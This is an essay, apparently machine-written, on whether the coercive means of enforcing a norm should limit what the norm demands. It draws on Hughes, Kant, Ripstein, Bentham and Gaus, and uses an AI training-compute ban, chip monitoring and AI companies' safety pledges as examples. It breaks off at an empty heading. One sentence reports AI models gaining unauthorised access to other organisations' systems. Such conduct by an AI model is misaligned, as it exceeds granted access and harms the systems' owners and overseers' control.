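# Should the coercive means of enforcing a norm limit what the norm may require?

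## What a norm requires and how it is enforced

A norm is a standard for what people must or must not do. Norms include moral duties, such as the duty to keep promises, as well as laws, contract terms and treaty articles. The content of a norm is what it requires, of whom, and with what exceptions. Most norms also have some means of enforcement, which is whatever people do to secure compliance, from monitoring and licences to penalties, physical prevention and forced shutdown.

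A good norm may have no acceptable means of enforcement. Almost everyone agrees that parents should not humiliate their children, but hardly anyone wants cameras in kitchens to catch those who do. It is unclear whether this is an objection only to the cameras, or whether the norm should also demand less because only cameras could make it effective. If some harsh means are acceptable after all, the value of what the norm protects may matter.

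Political philosophers have long studied the link between law and force. The link now has practical importance in the regulation of artificial intelligence, where several proposed rules could not work without close supervision of computers. The example from here on is one such rule, which bans training an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation.

### A limit on training

A modern AI model consists largely of a huge number of numerical settings called parameters. In training, engineers run a program that repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model does well at its task. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Both take arithmetic on specialised chips. People in the field call the amount of arithmetic "compute" and count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a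 multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions.

The rule already exists as a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP and to require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The 10^24 threshold is low, since by the estimates they cite, the existing models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took four and five times as much compute. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

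Grant, for the sake of argument, that the ban is a good idea. A government could enforce it in at least three ways:

- (a) Reports. Each developer tells a regulator how much compute its training runs used. This is cheap and leaves everyone else alone, but it relies on honesty. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, who also worked on the draft treaty, notes that governments content with company reporting or legal liability may have little use for comprehensive monitoring, and that they accept much lower assurance in exchange.
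- (b) Licences and inspections. A developer needs permission before a large run, and someone checks what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, collected the measures that eight proposals for international agreements contain. Among them are licences for developers, approval before training, resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the declaration was true. If doubt remains, the inspectors have the chips switched off.
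- (c) Limits on who may own advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would let nobody keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip) outside a monitored facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contains a companion measure, a central registry of who owns which chips and where, which the parties to every sale would have to update.

A cap of sixteen unsupervised chips makes a forbidden run too slow to be worth trying. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen of them at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while ten thousand would need little more than a day.

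All three versions ban the same thing, but they burden different people. Reporting affects a small number of developers, while the ownership limit affects anyone with three eight-chip servers in one building, including people who never train models. Koopmanschap and Barten draw a similar distinction between an international agreement's rules, the institutions that apply them, and the technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance.

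Whether a rule counts as content or as a means of enforcement depends on which norm is under discussion. "Do not own more than sixteen unmonitored chips" is a means of enforcing the training ban, but it is also a norm with its own content, enforced through inspectors, searches and seizures. Someone who objects to the ownership limit may therefore be objecting to a means, if the norm under discussion is the training ban, or to content, if it is the limit itself. To keep the argument clear, the norm discussed here is the training ban unless stated otherwise.

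### Morals, laws, treaties and pledges

The means of enforcing the ban would depend on its form. As a moral norm, it would be enforced only by conscience and blame. As a law, it would bind everyone in a territory, and courts and police could apply it. As a treaty, it would bind states, and each state would have to bind its own companies. Under the draft, each party undertakes to prohibit and prevent the forbidden development within its borders. No world police force exists to deal with a state that cheats. Scher and colleagues would have the other parties begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and, if these fail, disrupt the offending project by other means. As a voluntary commitment, the ban would bind only the companies that signed it.

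Hughes (2013), in *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce*, distinguishes laws from mere advice without mentioning force. If people must follow a safety guideline, they must do so because safety requires it, and they would have to act the same way even if nobody had published the guideline. Most laws, by contrast, aim to change what people owe one another. Property law, for example, affects which acts count as wrongful theft. A legal system also claims to bind everyone in a territory, whereas a club binds only its members.

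The training ban illustrates Hughes's point. No moral reason favors a threshold of 10^24 FLOP over one twice as high. There may be a prior duty not to build something catastrophic, but if the exact figure binds anyone, that is because a body with authority chose it.

Many laws do not coerce anyone. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's example of wills: the law appears neither to require nor to discourage making one. A ban on large training runs, by contrast, is a direct requirement on conduct, and such requirements immediately raise the question of force.

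### Two accounts of coercion

Coercion here means making people comply by force or by the threat of a penalty. Philosophers disagree about which of the two explains what coercion is.

The more influential account in recent decades starts from threats. It goes back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, whose conditions appear in simplified form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. Put a regulator and a laboratory in the two roles. The regulator coerces the laboratory if and only if:

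1. the regulator aims to keep the laboratory from a large training run;
2. it communicates a claim to the laboratory;
3. the claim is that, if the run goes ahead, the regulator will bring about something that makes running less attractive than not running;
4. the laboratory finds this credible;
5. the laboratory does not do the run;
6. part of its reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

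On this account, coercion is pressure on an agent's will, and it occurs only if the agent gives in. A threat that the laboratory defies is at most attempted coercion. Direct force is not coercion, because a person dragged from a room has not chosen to leave.

In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) defends an older view that coercion is the use of a marked advantage in power to determine what another agent will or will not do. The model cases are force, violence and threats of either, so grabbing, manacling and imprisoning someone are central examples. Anderson takes his cue from J. R. Lucas, who asked in 1966 under what conditions decisions take effect "regardless of the recalcitrance of the bloody minded".

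Threats still coerce on Anderson's view, but they do so because of the power behind them. Parking fines are small, and some private associations impose much larger penalties on their members. But a member who has stopped caring about the association can ignore its penalty, while a driver cannot ignore a fine forever, because the state can keep escalating its response until it prevents him from doing much of anything. The same reasoning applies to laws whose pressure nobody feels. Few people in the West smoke opium, and Anderson doubts that many of the others abstain after weighing the punishment. The prohibition has kept them from even considering it, and is still coercive.

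The difference matters for the training ban because several of the proposed means fit the pressure account badly. If inspectors cut the power to a data centre, or customs officers seize a shipment of chips, the laboratory cannot train the model. Nobody has put a proposal to the laboratory, and it has not decided to comply. Anderson's account treats this as a clear case of coercion, but by Nozick's conditions no coercion has occurred, which is strange because these are the most forceful means available.

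It is harder to say whether monitoring is coercive. On the pressure account, it can contribute to coercion only by making a separate threat more credible, and only if the laboratory knows about it, so satellite images the laboratory never learns of put no pressure on it. Anderson does not discuss monitoring, but his account extends to it fairly naturally, because anyone who means to stop forbidden runs has to find them first, which makes monitoring part of acquiring the power to stop them. Even on his account, monitoring by people who could never act on what they saw would probably not be coercive. It might still be objectionable as an intrusion on privacy or trade secrets, so not every objection to a norm's means is an objection to coercion.

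Even the mildest option, a legal duty to report with a fine for false figures, has the same power behind it as the parking fine, though the same report made under a voluntary pledge would not. If the ban is a law, all three ways of enforcing it therefore rely on coercion at some point, and they differ in how much they intrude and on whom.

Some philosophers build wrongness into the definition of coercion. Alan Wertheimer holds, roughly, that a threat can coerce only if it would leave its target worse off than the target ought to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Edmundson concludes that a state that justly punishes wrongdoers does not coerce them by threatening to do so. Such a definition would settle too much in advance, because once someone had shown that the training ban was just and that its fines were just punishments, the fines would no longer count as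 coercion and would need no special defence. Anderson's account suits the present question better because it lets one identify the coercion first and then ask whether anything justifies it.

### How means could limit content

Suppose that only searches of private homes could stop people from assembling forbidden clusters of chips, and that such searches are impermissible. Someone who concludes from this that the means of enforcement limit the content of the norm could be making any of three claims.

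The norm could be wrong in principle. On this view, nobody has a duty to stay below 10^24 FLOP, because a demand that no one may enforce is not a genuine demand. This is hard to believe of moral norms, since parents have a duty not to humiliate their children even if no one may put cameras in their kitchens to enforce it. It is easier to believe of laws, if one thinks a government has the authority to command something only if it also has the authority to compel it.

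A more modest claim is that the norm is right in principle but no government should adopt it. On this view, people ought to stay below the threshold, but a law requiring this would either lead to the searches or constrain only honest people.

The claim could instead be that governments should adopt a narrower version of the norm. Concerns about enforcement already shape the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues set the ownership limit at sixteen chips partly so that ordinary people would not break it, since hardly any individuals own that many. Enforcement is also part of the reason the treaty restricts training. Barnett writes that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a rule about running dangerous models would have to cover far more machines.

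But people who object to a means of enforcing a norm may add a second norm instead of narrowing the first. Scher and colleagues foresee that, as training methods improve, ordinary home computers could become dangerous. They doubt whether anyone could monitor consumer machines, and add that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so". Rather than exempt dangerous training at home, they propose a second norm to restrict the research that would make it possible, though the first norm allowed that research.

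The claim that a norm cannot in fact be enforced is a separate one. Koopmanschap and Barten study only that claim, setting aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. They define an "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold, or equivalent measure, at which a policy stops working. Satellite surveillance, for instance, reliably detects facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about ten thousand H100s, but it may miss smaller ones even if nobody objects to its use.

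The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse, because what a government can enforce depends on what it may do. A satellite will not find seventeen chips in a garage, but police officers with the right to enter any garage might. Someone who calls the ban unenforceable may mean that nobody could find the chips, or that nobody should search for them that way. Better detection technology would resolve the first objection but could well strengthen the second.

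The question of principle has two main answers. On the separation view, which Hughes defends for law, a norm can be justified even if enforcing it coercively is not, so an objection to how it is enforced is not by itself an objection to what it requires. On the package view, a coercive norm is justified only together with the enforcement it needs, so anyone who rejects that enforcement must also give up the norm or change what it requires.

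## Whether a right to make a rule includes a right to enforce it

Critics of a proposed law often argue that it would be wrong to force people to comply with it. Hughes thinks such arguments rest on an unstated assumption, that a government may make a law only if it may also enforce it by coercion. He rejects the assumption in four steps:

1. Law without coercion is conceivable.
2. In a society of morally very good people, such law would bind everyone.
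3. Any mechanism of coercive enforcement will sometimes injure innocent people, so a right to coerce always needs a justification.
4. In actual societies, whether such a justification exists depends on the facts and on how much the particular law matters. The right to make the law does not settle it.

He begins with three conditions that are together enough for a legal system: legislatures and courts make rules about matters that every effective government regulates, the rules morally bind everyone in a territory, and they bind partly because those bodies made them. None of these conditions includes force, so law without coercion is possible if some society could meet them without using force.

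He imagines a society of people who are committed to treating each other justly, reason competently about morality and never suffer from weakness of will. Most of them follow their published code of property rules because they think it is good, but it also has to bind those who dislike it. Someone who would merely be better off under another code has no excuse for disobeying, because that code would disadvantage somebody else, and no code could bind everyone if such complaints counted. Someone who thinks the code unfair may be right, but unless it is grossly unjust, it is better for everyone to follow one tolerable code than for some to follow a better one alone. Court rulings bind for the same reason when two people disagree in good faith about who owns a field. This society's laws and judgments therefore bind people even though nobody ever uses force.

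Coercion would do some harm even there. Courts that impose penalties will sometimes punish an innocent person, even if the judges are honest, because evidence can be misleading. Direct force can add a second injury to a court's mistake. If a court wrongly decides that a painting is stolen and the police break into a house to take it, the residents lose both the painting and their privacy, whereas people who simply obeyed the court would lose only the painting. Hughes infers that a government has a right to coerce only if enforcement solves a more important problem than the one it creates.

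Very good people would deliberately break the law only out of honest moral disagreement. His example is a group of activists who free captive animals of an intelligent species because they think owning such animals is close to kidnapping. Even if these activists are mistaken, other dissenters will be right, so a state that enforces every contested law will sometimes force people to do wrong. He thinks the state's mistakes should weigh more than the private wrongs that enforcement would prevent, because it is arguably worse to commit a wrong than to allow one, and because officials act in the name of all citizens.

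Real people also break the law out of greed and malice, and Hughes accepts that governments may sometimes use force against them. But governments must justify the use of force separately for each law. In a society divided by ethnic prejudice, for example, the police and juries might be a greater threat to minorities than the crimes they were supposed to prevent. Adding up the harms on each side isn't enough either, because it matters who bears them, and a wrongly punished person also bears the stigma of an official judgment of guilt.

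He concludes that one cannot "straightforwardly" reject a law on the ground that coercing compliance would be wrong. The qualification leaves room for arguments that add a premise, such as that the law would stop binding anyone if nobody enforced it.

Hughes distinguishes having no right to coerce from having no acceptable way to exercise that right. A government so poor that it could punish people only by flogging them or keeping them in filthy prisons might still have the right in the abstract. Someone who objects to searching garages for chips is rejecting one means of enforcing the training ban. If a law can be justified when all coercion is wrong, it can surely be justified when one form of coercion is wrong, so the objection doesn't show that the ban is unjustified.

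### Force in defence of freedom

Immanuel Kant held the opposite view, that the authorization to coerce is part of what it means to have a right and so needs no separate defence. His central argument, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, is that if someone uses his freedom in a way that wrongfully hinders the freedom of others, force against him is "a hindering of a hindrance to freedom" and so is consistent with freedom. The passage is quoted in *Kant's Justification of State Authority and Its Limits*, an essay on Libertarianism.org.

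Arthur Ripstein (2004), in *Authority and Coercion*, explains why a right to make a rule might include a right to enforce it. For Kant, freedom is independence from other people's choices, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. People wrong each other when they interfere with what someone else may use to set and pursue her own purposes, above all her body and her property. Suppose a guest at a party takes another guest's coat, having forgotten that he came without one. The owner may take it back because it is hers, even if he goes on insisting that it is his, and she need not show that this will make guests more careful. He loses nothing he was entitled to, so she needs no special justification for taking it.

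Ripstein therefore objects to the usual order of questions, which he traces to John Stuart Mill. Followers of Mill ask first what people ought to do, and then which of those things the state may force them to do. They have trouble with the second question because hardly anyone believes that a duty's importance alone justifies forcing people to perform it. Ripstein instead starts by asking how people may be forced to treat each other. In a later book, *Force and Freedom* (2009), he treats making, applying and enforcing law as raising the same problem, since each involves somebody's choice and has to be reconciled with the freedom of the people it binds.

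The state is needed because people of good will can disagree about whether a coat was abandoned or whether two people had a contract. If each enforces his own view, the stronger wins. A legislature and courts settle what the rights are, and an executive ensures that everyone can rely on them equally. In Ripstein's version of the package view, where any of these institutions is missing, people may have ethical duties to respect each other's property but no legal ones.

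The training ban fits Ripstein's view fairly well. He notes that people owe each other adequate care, but that this duty does not specify how much care is adequate, so a public body has to decide. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP could be such a decision. His view allows only means of enforcement that can apply to everyone and that restrict freedom no more than they must to stop the wrong. A Kantian could therefore reject garage searches and keep the ban, as long as some other form of force remained permissible.

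Hughes replies that it is unclear how freedom requires other people's conduct to be limited. It may require only a normative limit: others have no right to interfere and owe compensation if they do. Very good people can have that without force, and can recognise it publicly in codes, deeds and wills. Or freedom may require an empirical limit: nobody is able to interfere without being made to pay compensation. In that case nobody is free anywhere, because some wrongdoers leave no evidence and judges can be corrupt or negligent. Either way, he argues, coercion would give very good people nothing they lacked.

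The choice between a bare moral entitlement and a perfect guarantee seems too stark. Ripstein compared the assurance a state provides to hiring a bonded contractor. The contractor can still damage the house, but the bond assures the owner that someone will pay if he does. Hughes can point out that bonds sometimes fail too but are still worth having, so an assurance can fall between the two. But the bond does not show that a good society needs coercion. An insurer that kept its promises would serve as well, and very good people would keep theirs without being coerced.

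The activists are a harder case for Hughes. If nobody stops them, other people keep their animals only as long as the activists choose not to interfere, which is the kind of dependence Kant objected to. Hughes compares the wrongs the state would commit by intervening with those it would prevent. A Kantian would reject this comparison, because a court can settle the question on behalf of everyone and the activists cannot. So Hughes seems right that a law can bind without coercion, but it is less clear that his very good people would have no right to coerce anyone.

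In actual societies both sides accept some coercion, and they disagree mainly about the burden of proof. For a Kantian, a government entitled to ban large training runs needs only to find a form of force that is general and no harsher than necessary. For Hughes, the government must also show that enforcing the ban would solve a worse problem than it creates. If it cannot, it may keep the ban as a law without coercion.

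### Principles and devices

Enforcement may matter even less to the moral principles behind a law. In the later chapters of *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen separates fundamental principles of justice from rules of regulation. The Crooked Timber blog post *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) quotes his argument that people adopt rules of regulation for the effects they expect. To judge whether those effects are good, they need other principles, which express convictions that do not depend on any facts. Rules of regulation may also serve values other than justice, and privacy could presumably be one of them.

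If this is right, the harms of enforcement count only against rules of regulation. For instance, the harm that cameras in kitchens would do has no bearing on whether humiliating a child is unjust.

The 10^24 threshold is clearly a rule of regulation, since Scher and colleagues propose it for its effects. But as the Crooked Timber post points out, a norm can depend on facts without being a rule of regulation. "Do not train a model that will escape human control" applies only because of facts about AI, yet it can be read as a statement of what developers owe to everyone else. An objection to searches might count against the threshold but not against that duty.

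Cohen's distinction is controversial. Some philosophers hold that principles of justice exist to govern institutions, in which case what institutions can do may matter even to the most basic principles. The distinction also gives the separation view only limited support, because laws are rules of regulation, so the burdens of enforcing them may count against them. Hughes would add that the burdens of coercion count against a law only if somebody is going to coerce, whereas Gerald Gaus counts the burdens of enforcement when assessing whether the rule itself is justified.

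### A tax on competitors

The separation view is hardest to defend where people compete. Most laws remain binding even when some people break them. Hughes argues that if a tenth of consumers evade a tax, the others can pay it without ruining themselves and still owe it. Likewise, if a few people steal bicycles, everyone else still has a duty not to.

Suppose businesses in a highly competitive market owe a tax that funds important public goods, and nobody enforces it. A few owners who care little about the public good keep the money and gain an advantage. If paying would put the other firms at risk, it is unreasonable to demand that they pay unless they can be fairly confident their competitors will too. A few evaders can therefore remove everyone's obligation to pay, including that of owners who very much want to.

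Hughes answers that the government could provide this confidence without coercion by collecting the tax in regular instalments and publishing who has paid. He adds that the problem arises only for agents in competitive markets.

Publication would work well where firms hold back only because they suspect that others aren't paying. A firm that is willing to pay if others do can check whether they have, and because each instalment is small, it risks little by going first. Publication works less well against firms that don't mind being exposed. Once honest firms see from the list that two competitors have paid nothing, they know they are at a disadvantage, and by Hughes's own reasoning they may no longer owe the tax. Publication then helps only if exposure leads the evaders to pay. Hughes thinks it could, since people care what others think of them and customers may avoid firms they regard as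 dishonest, but he admits he can't say how much compliance these motives would produce.

Unlike many other norms, a tax also lets the government know who has complied, because it receives the money. Developers comply with the training ban by not doing the banned training, so nobody receives anything that shows they complied. A regulator could publish developers' own reports, but checking them would take inspections, which publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

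### Pledges by AI developers

AI companies already face a version of this problem, because many of their safety commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), an executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

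Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is close to the honest firms' complaint about the tax. But Anthropic also writes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it released itself because of what it expected competitors to do.

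Anthropic had also made a promise, and its original terms did not depend on what anyone else did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the promise, and that breaking it has made later trust and coordination harder, between companies and with governments. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance. The tax example does not answer his criticism, because it explains why people may stop contributing to a shared effort when others do not contribute, not why they may break a promise. Anthropic can still argue that keeping the promise would have made the world less safe, but then it needs to show that this was likely enough to outweigh what it owed to those who had relied on the promise.

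The version in force since July 2026 makes the duty to delay conditional. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that come with a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic commits to delay in two situations:

- (a) It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
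- (b) It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay as long as it needs to match their safety.

If several developers are close together and one of them is careless, neither commitment applies. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. The honest firms are in this situation, and here the lack of enforcement has changed what the norm requires. A duty to pause when safeguards are inadequate has become a duty to do so only if competitors are either far behind or safe. An argument for such a change can survive Hughes's criticism, because it relies on the extra premise that nobody can reasonably demand the sacrifice without some assurance about others. That premise applies equally whether enforcement is missing because it would be wrong or because nobody has set it up.

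Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. Its remedy is disclosure, as with published tax payments. Its policy requires it to publish reports on the risks of its models, which outsiders review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one of these goals in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. But Anthropic set this goal and judged its own success, and its disclosures do not reveal what its competitors are doing. It thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, which in practice could mean binding law.

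The White House accord covers more companies but provides less assurance. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

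Hughes sees nothing absurd in a commitment that binds morally but that nobody may enforce. But the signatories compete with one another, and the accord gives them little reason to trust that the others will comply. *US AI accord* (Business Standard, 2026) notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single method of testing. It leaves standards to later meetings between the companies. Each auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires publication, so Meta, for example, could not learn from these arrangements whether Google was complying. Companies sometimes disclose embarrassing incidents anyway. Before the signing, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Coverage from the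 days after the signing mentions no agreed standard or completed audit, so it is too early to tell from that coverage whether the companies will comply.

Anthropic has since gone further than the accord asks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause is some evidence that a company can restrain itself in a competitive market without being forced to. It is weaker evidence that a rule against dangerous development could work without enforcement, because a company can keep training models it does not release, and competitors cannot be sure how long a voluntary pause will last.

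## Counting the costs of enforcement in the case for a rule

Hughes treats making a law and enforcing it as two decisions, but legislatures usually make them together. A parliament that bans something expects the police to enforce the ban, so it is choosing between an enforced ban and no ban. If so, the harm that enforcement does belongs in the case for or against the ban.

This argument for the package view is more practical than Kant's. It relies only on the observation that monitoring and punishment hurt people and cost money, and requires no theory of what a right is. Utilitarians, who judge laws by their effects on everyone's happiness, have argued this way since the eighteenth century.

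### Bentham, Mill and Hooker

Jeremy Bentham thought all punishment bad in itself, because it hurts someone, and held that only the prevention of something worse could excuse it. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) he listed four kinds of case in which a government should not punish:

- Groundless: the act does no harm on the whole, for instance because the person affected consented to it.
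- Inefficacious: punishment cannot prevent the act, for instance because the offender is a small child or had no way of knowing the law.
- Unprofitable: punishment would prevent some harm but cause more.
- Needless: something cheaper would prevent the harm just as well. Bentham thought that people should fight mistaken ideas about duty with arguments, not penalties.

Unprofitable punishment is the case that matters most here, and Bentham took a broad view of the harm punishment does. Prisoners and their families suffer, and offenders still at large fear being caught. People who obey also lose something, because they have to give up what they wanted to do, so a law can be a burden even when everyone complies with it.

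Later in the book Bentham used the same four cases to work out where legislation should stop. He thought drunkenness was harmful, but that no penalty could eliminate it and that a legislator who tried would cause far more misery than drink does. He therefore left sobriety to what he called private ethics. On his view, the harm done by enforcement limits what the law may require, but not what other norms may require.

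John Stuart Mill extended the link with punishment to morality, so that every moral norm comes with a sanction. In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he claimed that calling an act wrong implies that the person who does it ought to be punished by the law, by other people's disapproval or, failing both, by "the reproaches of his own conscience". In his view, an act that does not warrant even guilt may be foolish or unattractive, but it is not wrong.

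The sanction can, however, be as mild as guilt, which requires no surveillance in the home, so Mill's claim hardly limits what morality may demand. Mill also explained why the law punishes so much less than morality condemns. He wrote that people would gladly see the law correct injustice down to the smallest details if they were not rightly afraid of giving officials so much power over individuals.

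In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker defends a form of rule-consequentialism, the view that the right moral rules are those with the best consequences. Roughly, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code that would do the most expected good if the overwhelming majority of each new generation came to accept it. Hooker counts the burden of teaching the code when he works out how much good it would do, so that burden can affect what morality requires.

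A rule that people must give away everything they do not strictly need might do more good than any other if everybody followed it. But parents and schools would have to work against strong feelings in every child, and many children would grow up guilty or resentful. A more modest duty to help could do more good once the difficulty and harm of teaching each rule are counted, and on Hooker's view the modest duty would then be the true one. Nobody in this example enforces the rule, at least not by coercion. Cohen would presumably reply that Hooker has described good rules of regulation, not fundamental principles.

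Hooker imagines that about 90 per cent of people will accept the code, partly because a code that everyone accepted would need no rules for dealing with murderers and thieves. Any theory that counts the costs of enforcement needs a similar assumption, since those costs depend on how many people would break the rule.

### Gaus's argument

Bentham adds up gains and losses across people, so a large benefit to most can outweigh a heavy burden on a few. Gerald Gaus, an American political philosopher, thought that this failed to treat the few as free and equal. Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, and in his later book *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), asked whether each person has reason to accept a law, given its enforcement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

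1. Nobody may coerce a free and equal person without a justification that holds for her.
2. Laws are coercive, so a law needs a justification that holds for every member of the public. Gaus takes people with the views they actually have and corrects only their errors of logic.
3. Each of them must therefore think that the law's benefits outweigh its costs, compared with having no law on the matter. Coercion is one of the costs.
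4. Coercion comes in degrees, and a more coercive law needs greater benefits to make up for it.
5. People disagree about how bad coercion is. Since the law must be acceptable to all of them, those who mind coercion most set the limit.
6. Many ambitious laws therefore fail, including some that most people would welcome.

The argument does not require everyone to agree on the best law. *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Lister 2011) reproduces an example in which four citizens consider four proposals, A to D. All four prefer either A or B to no law. Two prefer no law to C, and another prefers no law to D. That leaves A and B, which Gaus calls the eligible set. The citizens may choose between them by voting or by some other reasonable procedure.

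Gaus applied the argument to economic systems. He thought everyone has reason to prefer enforced property rights to anarchy, and a basic safety net to none. He expected more resistance to the taxes needed to spread wealth widely, as John Rawls wanted. In 2010 he concluded that the argument allows a range of liberal systems, some of them egalitarian, but tends to favour those with less redistribution.

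Hughes and Gaus disagree less than it might seem. Gaus wanted a justified law to be one that people have reason to treat as binding, not just one that officials may enforce. But his case against ambitious laws depends on the cost of coercing people, and that cost would disappear if a government sincerely renounced coercion.

### What to compare a law with

Gaus compares a law with having no law on the matter, which can be a very low standard. A harsh law may be better than no law and still be much harsher than it needs to be. One could instead require that everyone prefer the law to every less coercive alternative. Lister calls this the incremental version of the principle, because it requires justifying each additional bit of coercion.

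Gaus rejects the incremental version. He imagines Alf, who supports a mild law, telling Betty that she must accept it too, since she supports a harsher one. Betty may deny this because she believes that the benefits appear only once there is enough coercion, so the mild law is worse than none. Lister answers that if Betty thinks the mild law is better than nothing, Alf can still ask her to justify the difference. He worries instead that the incremental version favours whoever dislikes coercion most. The more finely one distinguishes between degrees of coercion, the closer the most libertarian reasonable citizen comes to being a dictator.

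The other standard also has a problem, because its result depends on which measures count as one law. Suppose some people reasonably object to a ban on smoking in bars, so the ban fails when judged alone. A legislature could make it part of a single policy that also bans smoking on aeroplanes. The alternative is then no smoking law at all, and if even the objectors think that is worse, the ban in bars passes because people want the ban on aeroplanes.

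One could defend the draft treaty on AI training in the same way. A person who would rather have the whole treaty than none may still object to its rule that nobody may keep more than sixteen unmonitored chips. Her objection should not be dismissed just because the rule is in the same document as the training ban. It would lose much of its force if the ban could not work without the chip limit, because the two could not then be judged separately. A package argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the parts of the package depend on one another.

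### Whether coercion comes in measurable degrees

Gaus needs some measure of coercion to say that ambitious laws are more coercive. According to Mises Wire's *A Procapitalist Philosopher*, a sympathetic article about Gaus from a libertarian institute, Will Wilkinson objected to using the size of the demand, which would make a tax of 80 per cent more coercive than a tax of 20 per cent. A robber does not coerce five people more severely if their wallets happen to be full, because he makes the same threat and only gets more money.

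Gaus replied that higher taxes lead more people to evade them, so the state has to put more effort into finding evaders and will rely increasingly on the criminal law. He thought it "hopelessly utopian" to expect anything else. He also argued that a very high tax closes off options. If it takes 80 per cent of what people earn, many kinds of work are hardly worth doing, much as a railway line might as well be closed if nobody can afford the fare.

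The point about evasion is a good answer to Wilkinson because it ties the amount of coercion to what officials have to do, not to what the law requires of people, and these can differ. The limit of sixteen chips requires nothing of someone who never wanted a chip, yet checking that nobody breaks it could take a great deal of surveillance. But the answer also makes Gaus's argument depend on an empirical claim, because a demanding law that people obey willingly may need less coercion than a trivial one that they resent.

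Bou-Habib (2016), in *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism*, doubts that higher taxes need more enforcement. People are more likely to pay if they think the system is just, and citizens who grew up under a more equal system might pay more willingly than people do now. The evidence from existing countries is mixed, and in some comparisons non-compliance falls as tax rates rise. Bou-Habib adds that even if higher taxes do need more enforcement, Sweden and Denmark collect them without draconian measures, though he does not claim that this would hold at every level of taxation.

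Bou-Habib's more radical objection is that low taxes are coercive too, an idea he takes from Cohen. Suppose one person owns a town house and a country house and another is homeless. If the state transfers the town house to the homeless person, it threatens to punish the owner if he doesn't hand it over and the homeless person if she moves into the country house. If the state leaves things as they are, it threatens to punish the homeless person for moving into either house, which also makes two threats. People overlook this because they take existing property for granted. Bou-Habib concludes that redistribution changes who is coerced and need not increase the total amount of coercion.

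Gaus could reply that the state does not coerce anyone by protecting what people already own. A state that stops people from stealing kidneys seems very different from one that takes them from some citizens to give to others. Bou-Habib answers that hardly anyone disputes people's ownership of their kidneys, whereas people do dispute how much of their property they are entitled to keep when the state taxes them. To say that owners are entitled to all of it would assume an answer to that dispute, as definitions that build wrongness into coercion tend to do.

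The point about property weakens Gaus's argument against redistribution more than it weakens a similar argument against a prohibition. A country without a training ban still uses coercion, because its police will remove protesters who try to switch off a data centre. But the police would also do this under a ban, which would add a threat against developers to the existing threat against trespassers. Transferring a house, by contrast, replaces one threat with another. So a critic of the ban can still object that it increases coercion, and its defenders have to show that the increase is worth it.

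### An invented example

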